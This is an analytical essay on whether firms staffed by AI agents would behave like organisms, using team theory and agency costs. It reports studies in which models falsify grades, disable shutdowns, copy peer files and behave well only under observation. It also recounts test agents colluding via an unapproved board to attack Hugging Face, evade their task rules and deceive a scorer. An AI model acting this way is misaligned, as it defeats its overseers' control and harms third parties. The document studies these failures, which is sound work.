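West and colleagues doubt that policing alone is enough to keep the members of a natural group cooperating. Among groups of a single species, complex bodies and fully committed insect societies evolved only from clonal or monogamous groups, which had little competition to repress. They think complete repression is hard to evolve because each extra bit of policing tends to bring a smaller benefit. A firm's owners face a similar limit, because a stricter audit can cost more than it saves.

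This suggests that better policing alone is unlikely to make a firm staffed by humans resemble a body. AI staff could make a larger difference because a firm can copy them, and copying is a closer substitute for common descent than any hiring policy.

### Would identical interests be enough?

An organism needs parts that depend on one another and have little conflict. West and colleagues classify social aphids as having negligible conflict but not as a new kind of individual, because the aphids that breed can still do so without the others. Stingless *Melipona* bees depend on one another completely, but a wasteful 5 to 14% of them compete to become queens.

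Even people who want the same thing can lose output if they know different things. In their team theory, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner study this problem by assuming all members share one goal. Suppose a salesman has to accept or refuse a rush order, and only the plant manager knows whether the plant has room for it, which it does half the time. If the salesman accepts, the firm earns $100 when there is room and loses $60 when there isn't.

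If the salesman knew which case he was in, he would accept only the profitable orders, and the firm would earn $50 per order on average. Without that information, he does best to accept every order, and the firm earns $20. The missing information therefore costs the firm $30 an order, even though he and the plant manager both care only about its profits.

He could ask her. If asking costs $10 in time and delay, the firm earns $40 on average. If asking costs $40, he does better not to ask. Shared interests help because she has no reason to lie. If she preferred a quiet week and always claimed the plant was full, he would learn to ignore her, and the firm would be back at $20. So when asking costs $10, identical interests recover $20 of the missing $30, and the other $10 goes to communication.

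A similar pattern appears in bacteria, which use small signalling molecules to coordinate the release of substances that help them grow. West and colleagues report experiments in which selection favoured this signalling when relatedness was high and worked against it when relatedness was low.

AI staff might pass on information with much less time and effort than people do, a gain separate from any gain in loyalty. But the firm would still have to choose who tells what to whom. If each of 100 departments sent every other one a daily report, each would receive 99 reports and have to decide which mattered.

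A firm also has to decide who does what. Paul Smaldino argues that many important traits of human groups depend on how members with different roles are organised, not just on whether they cooperate. A football team made up entirely of goalkeepers, for example, would play badly however well they cooperated.

Exact copies can find it harder than people do to divide up work. A firm might start ten copies of an AI agent with the same instructions and give them ten jobs to divide among themselves. If they all reason in the same way from the same information, they may all choose the same job. If each picks one at random, they will cover only about six and a half of the ten jobs on average. A manager or a numbered list would solve the problem, but both are forms of organisation, which a shared goal doesn't supply. Similarly, liver and nerve cells have almost the same genes but develop differently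 because they receive different signals.

### The use of an employee who says no

Self-interest can also protect a firm. Suppose a chief executive offers an accountant $50,000 to hide a $10 million loss from the board until he has collected his bonus. She thinks there is a 10% chance of being caught and losing a professional licence worth $1 million in future earnings. Her expected loss is $100,000, so she refuses even if she cares nothing for the shareholders. If she has a conscience or fears prison, she may also tell the board.

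An AI accountant with no licence to lose might hide the loss if its objective is to do what the chief executive asks, but would report it if its objective is the owners' wealth. If the owners wanted to hide a dangerous fault from customers, though, staff who completely shared their objective would have no reason to object unless they expected the fault to cost the owners money. A human employee might warn the customers because she cares about them, or because her own family uses the product.

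Private interests can also keep people quiet. A junior engineer who sees a flaw in her boss's favourite design may say nothing because she wants a promotion. An AI engineer without a career would not have that reason for silence, so removing private interests could increase dissent within a firm in some cases and reduce it in others.

A developer could train AI staff to refuse to falsify accounts no matter who asks. That commitment to honesty would count as a private interest if the term covers anything staff pursue other than the firm's objective. Owners still have good reason to want AI staff to have at least this one, because the firm may one day have a dishonest chief executive.

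## What AI agents have done when placed in organisations

The closest example of a firm with AI staff is probably a company that builds AI agents and uses them for its own work. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure is Anthropic's own. People still review the code, and this has become the slowest step. It is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't will limit the speed of the whole.

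If a project takes 60 hours of writing code and 40 of reviewing it, AI agents that write ten times faster cut the total from 100 hours to 46, making the project only about twice as fast. Review is a form of monitoring. A firm could safely drop it only if it knew that its AI staff made few mistakes and had no aims of their own, and the amount of code they write is not evidence of either.

When AI staff cost a firm money, the cause may not be a private interest. Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing staff order 5,000 boxes of gloves when the firm needs 500. There are at least four possible explanations:

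| Cause | What happened | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | One of them added a zero. | A check on unusual orders |
| Poor coordination | Ten copies each ordered 500 boxes. | A shared list of orders |
| Badly specified objective | The firm scored them only on how rarely it ran out of stock. | A score that includes the cost of storage |
| Private interest | They wanted to help the AI agent that sells the gloves stay in use. | Different AI staff, or controls they can't evade |

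The order looks the same in each case. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change the instructions, the score or the other people and AI agents involved, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Teams that fail without a motive

Many failures in teams of AI agents can happen even if no agent has a motive to cause them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular software frameworks for coordinating AI agents. With help from six experts, they analysed how the teams handled more than 200 tasks. On standard tests, the teams often did little better than a single AI agent.

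Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of each group: unclear roles and instructions, breakdowns in communication between AI agents, and too little checking of the results. The second group also includes conflicting objectives, which do not necessarily reflect private interests, because a designer can create them by accident. If she tells one AI agent to finish a program by noon and another to reject any program with a flaw, they will obstruct each other by doing what she asked.

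A team can also do worse than one AI agent because it has to hand work over. Suppose a job has five steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Working alone, it completes the job correctly 77% of the time. Five agents who do one step each have to make four handovers. If each handover loses something essential 5% of the time, the team succeeds only 63% of the time. Specialists would have to get each step right 99% of the time to match the single agent.

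Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because even capable members can fail badly in a poorly structured organisation. They studied older models, but newer results are consistent with this conclusion. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a single AI agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost.

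Poor coordination probably explains only some of the failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines published research with problems developers discussed on the code-sharing site GitHub. It sorts failures into 65 types, and 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart among Cemri and colleagues' 14. The older list does distinguish more finely between kinds of poor coordination.

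*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes research on debates between AI agents, in which pressure to agree sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. An AI accountant might therefore drop a valid objection even with no promotion at stake.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes AI agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from those that "fail competently" by pursuing goals of their own. Many of the failures it describes are incompetent, but only competent failures would support the view that AI staff have private interests.

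### Sparing a colleague

An AI agent that knowingly falsifies a colleague's grade may be a better example of agency costs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight models by a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Each model had to evaluate another AI agent at a fictional company or manage the server that held that agent's files. In one scenario, the model had to grade the other agent's work from A to C. The financial results showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which would cause the other agent to be shut down.

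All the models sometimes protected the other AI agent without being asked, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the other agent's files to a different server. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's files in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

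A badly chosen measure does not explain this behaviour well, because the models weren't trying to raise a score of their own. Plain error doesn't explain it well either, at least for Kimi K2.5. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with some new tests, used another model to classify Kimi's written reasoning. In 99% of the cases where Kimi misbehaved, it had recognised that it was going against its instructions and had given a reason for doing so.

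Protecting a colleague at the firm's expense is a private interest in the broad sense of the term, but it need not be loyalty to other AI systems. The replication also replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this test were about as lenient towards the human as towards the AI agent, so they may have been lenient towards colleagues in general.

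The comparison is rough because each combination of model, scenario and past relationship had only 50 trials. If leniency is around 50%, a comparison of two groups that size will usually fail to detect a real difference of 15 percentage points, so a moderate preference for AI or human colleagues could have gone unnoticed.

The behaviour also varies more than it should if it came from a settled interest. Gemini 3 Flash's rates in the replication differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it retested the model with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so.

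Even unstable leniency could seriously harm a firm if AI agents monitor one another. In the earlier example, a firm made 10% more copies each week of agents that gamed their scores than of honest ones, but kept the gaming agents rare by deleting 10% of them each week. If its AI monitors fail to report three in ten of the agents they should, the firm deletes only 7% a week, and the ratio of gaming to honest agents grows by 2.3% a week instead of shrinking by 1%. Starting from 1% of the staff, gaming agents would make up half of it in about four years.

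Training may change the form of the misbehaviour without removing it. The replication followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. Copying the other model's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A firm that tested only for copied files would have thought the problem was mostly solved. One small model is weak evidence, though, and larger ones may respond differently.

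### How contrived are the tests?

The scenarios are artificial, so the models might be role-playing. The company is invented, one grade decides whether an AI agent continues to exist, and in some versions the model reads a summary of how well it has worked with that agent. Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way. Other possible explanations include patterns in the training text, safety training that has given models too broad an idea of harm, and a genuine preference for keeping models running.

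Researchers had earlier found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced such results largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that language, which business prompts almost never contain, the risk fell almost to zero. This suggests that the models resisted shutdown because it would stop them finishing the job.

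A study that Elstner summarises also found little scheming in more realistic settings. In four settings, it gave AI agents chances to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals, which they hardly ever took. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming, but wording from real products rarely did.

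These results are the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to employ AI staff without private interests. They also show how a firm could itself create the problem by telling its AI staff to succeed at all costs.

Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents. At a rate of 3%, a firm whose AI staff had 10,000 opportunities to misbehave each year would have 300 incidents. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out. A model that behaves well in all of 50 trials could still have a true misbehaviour rate of almost 6%.

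The wording of the prompts does not fully explain why models protect their colleagues. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task. When the team ran the file-copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use to run AI agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the files frequently. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, added explicit instructions to comply, used the names of real AI providers, and included cases where protecting the other model would harm a trusted human partner. It reports that models resisted despite users' instructions.

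Knowing of another AI agent also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in an average of 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when it knew of another agent. A firm that tested its AI staff one at a time could therefore miss how they behave together.

### A common purpose, but not the principal's

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had staged a scenario about shutdowns. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

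OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of computer-security skills and meant to keep them isolated. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 used an unapproved message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

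Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 participants who joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons, including these:

| Reason for joining | Participants out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
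| Gaining access that others could share | 66 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other AI agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the pattern fits a badly specified objective better than ambition or a wish to survive. If the test counted an honest report that a task was impossible as a failure, as it presumably did, the only way to pass was to cheat. A sales manager creates the same incentive by setting a target that nobody can reach honestly.

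The objective was only part of the cause. The AI agents had clear instructions about which method to use, and they discussed this rule at length while trying to get round it. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. An agent committed to what OpenAI wanted, and not just to passing, would have stopped once it recognised this.

The AI agents cooperated well. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they tried to free-ride on others' work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts to others.

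Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Many of them thought they had little left to lose, so their volunteering may not show the self-sacrifice that Shulman expects from a superorganism. Suppose an agent believes it has a 5% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.05 expected passes and the others gain 3, so it will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own.

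Some were more reluctant. One promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. So even closely related AI agents disagreed somewhat over who should make the sacrifice.

The agents also sometimes coordinated poorly. They developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. They made a larger mistake in believing that the scorer would read the records of their work to check for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent much of their time trying to deceive such a scorer, although OpenAI was not using one.

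The agents cooperated with each other like parts of an organism, but they did not serve OpenAI in the same way. They were more like the insiders in Müller and Wärneryd's contest, who unite against the owner. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, and this similarity may have helped them cooperate. But an OpenAI researcher said that training had also taught them to collaborate with other AI agents in some cases, and the investigation did not separate the two explanations.

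A few agents recognised limits and kept to them. One decided that the attack was malicious and took no part. Another joined but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of some data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a person outside the test. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and none of them tried to alert a human.

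Over 90% of the 533 AI agents active on the board during the attack joined in. This rate does not apply to AI agents in general, because those that found the board were usually looking for a way round an impossible task. The tens of thousands of other agents were not necessarily well behaved, since most never appeared on the board and so may not have faced the choice.

The investigation had its own monitoring problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the AI agent it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. A reader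 commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body with full access and editorial independence.

### What a test of selection would measure

The message board shows how a practice can spread among AI agents. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox there, which no one ever used. About five hours later, another had the same idea independently because the main list had become too long. Others began to create mailboxes too, and the next day one agent deliberately copied an existing one. Some practices also outlasted the agents that started them. A later group found the old board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages.

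This is imitation and inheritance, but not yet selection within the firm. Wijk and colleagues did not find out whether AI agents that cheated or used the board were more likely to have their behaviour rewarded or copied. OpenAI says agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. If the cheating that followed earned them higher scores, training could have made it more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

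A test would have to separate increases in gaming caused by copying from those caused by honest agents starting to game on their own. Suppose a firm has 1,000 AI agents, 200 of which game their scores. It replaces them with a new generation, making three copies for every two gaming agents and one copy of each honest agent. The new generation has 300 gaming agents and 800 honest ones, so the gaming share rises from 20% to 27.3%. Then 40 of the honest copies start gaming on their own, raising the share to 30.9%. Selection accounts for 7.3 percentage points of the total rise, and independent starts account for the other 3.6.

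To measure this, researchers would have to record which AI agent each copy came from and check behaviour before and after copying. They would also need a comparison group, such as departments where the firm picks at random which AI agents to copy. If gaming spreads just as quickly there, high scores are not causing the spread. Restarting some copies without their notes would help to show how they inherit the habit. If those copies stop gaming, they probably inherited it through the notes. If they continue, the cause may be the model itself or the situation they face.

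A firm could also run a check like the one at the bank that abolished sales commissions, by changing the score for thousands of identical copies of an AI agent at once.

Finally, researchers would have to compare the departments' profits to confirm that the practice harms the firm. They would also need to detect gaming without relying on the score or on other copies of the same model, because if those copies did not report each other's gaming, it would look rare even as it spread.
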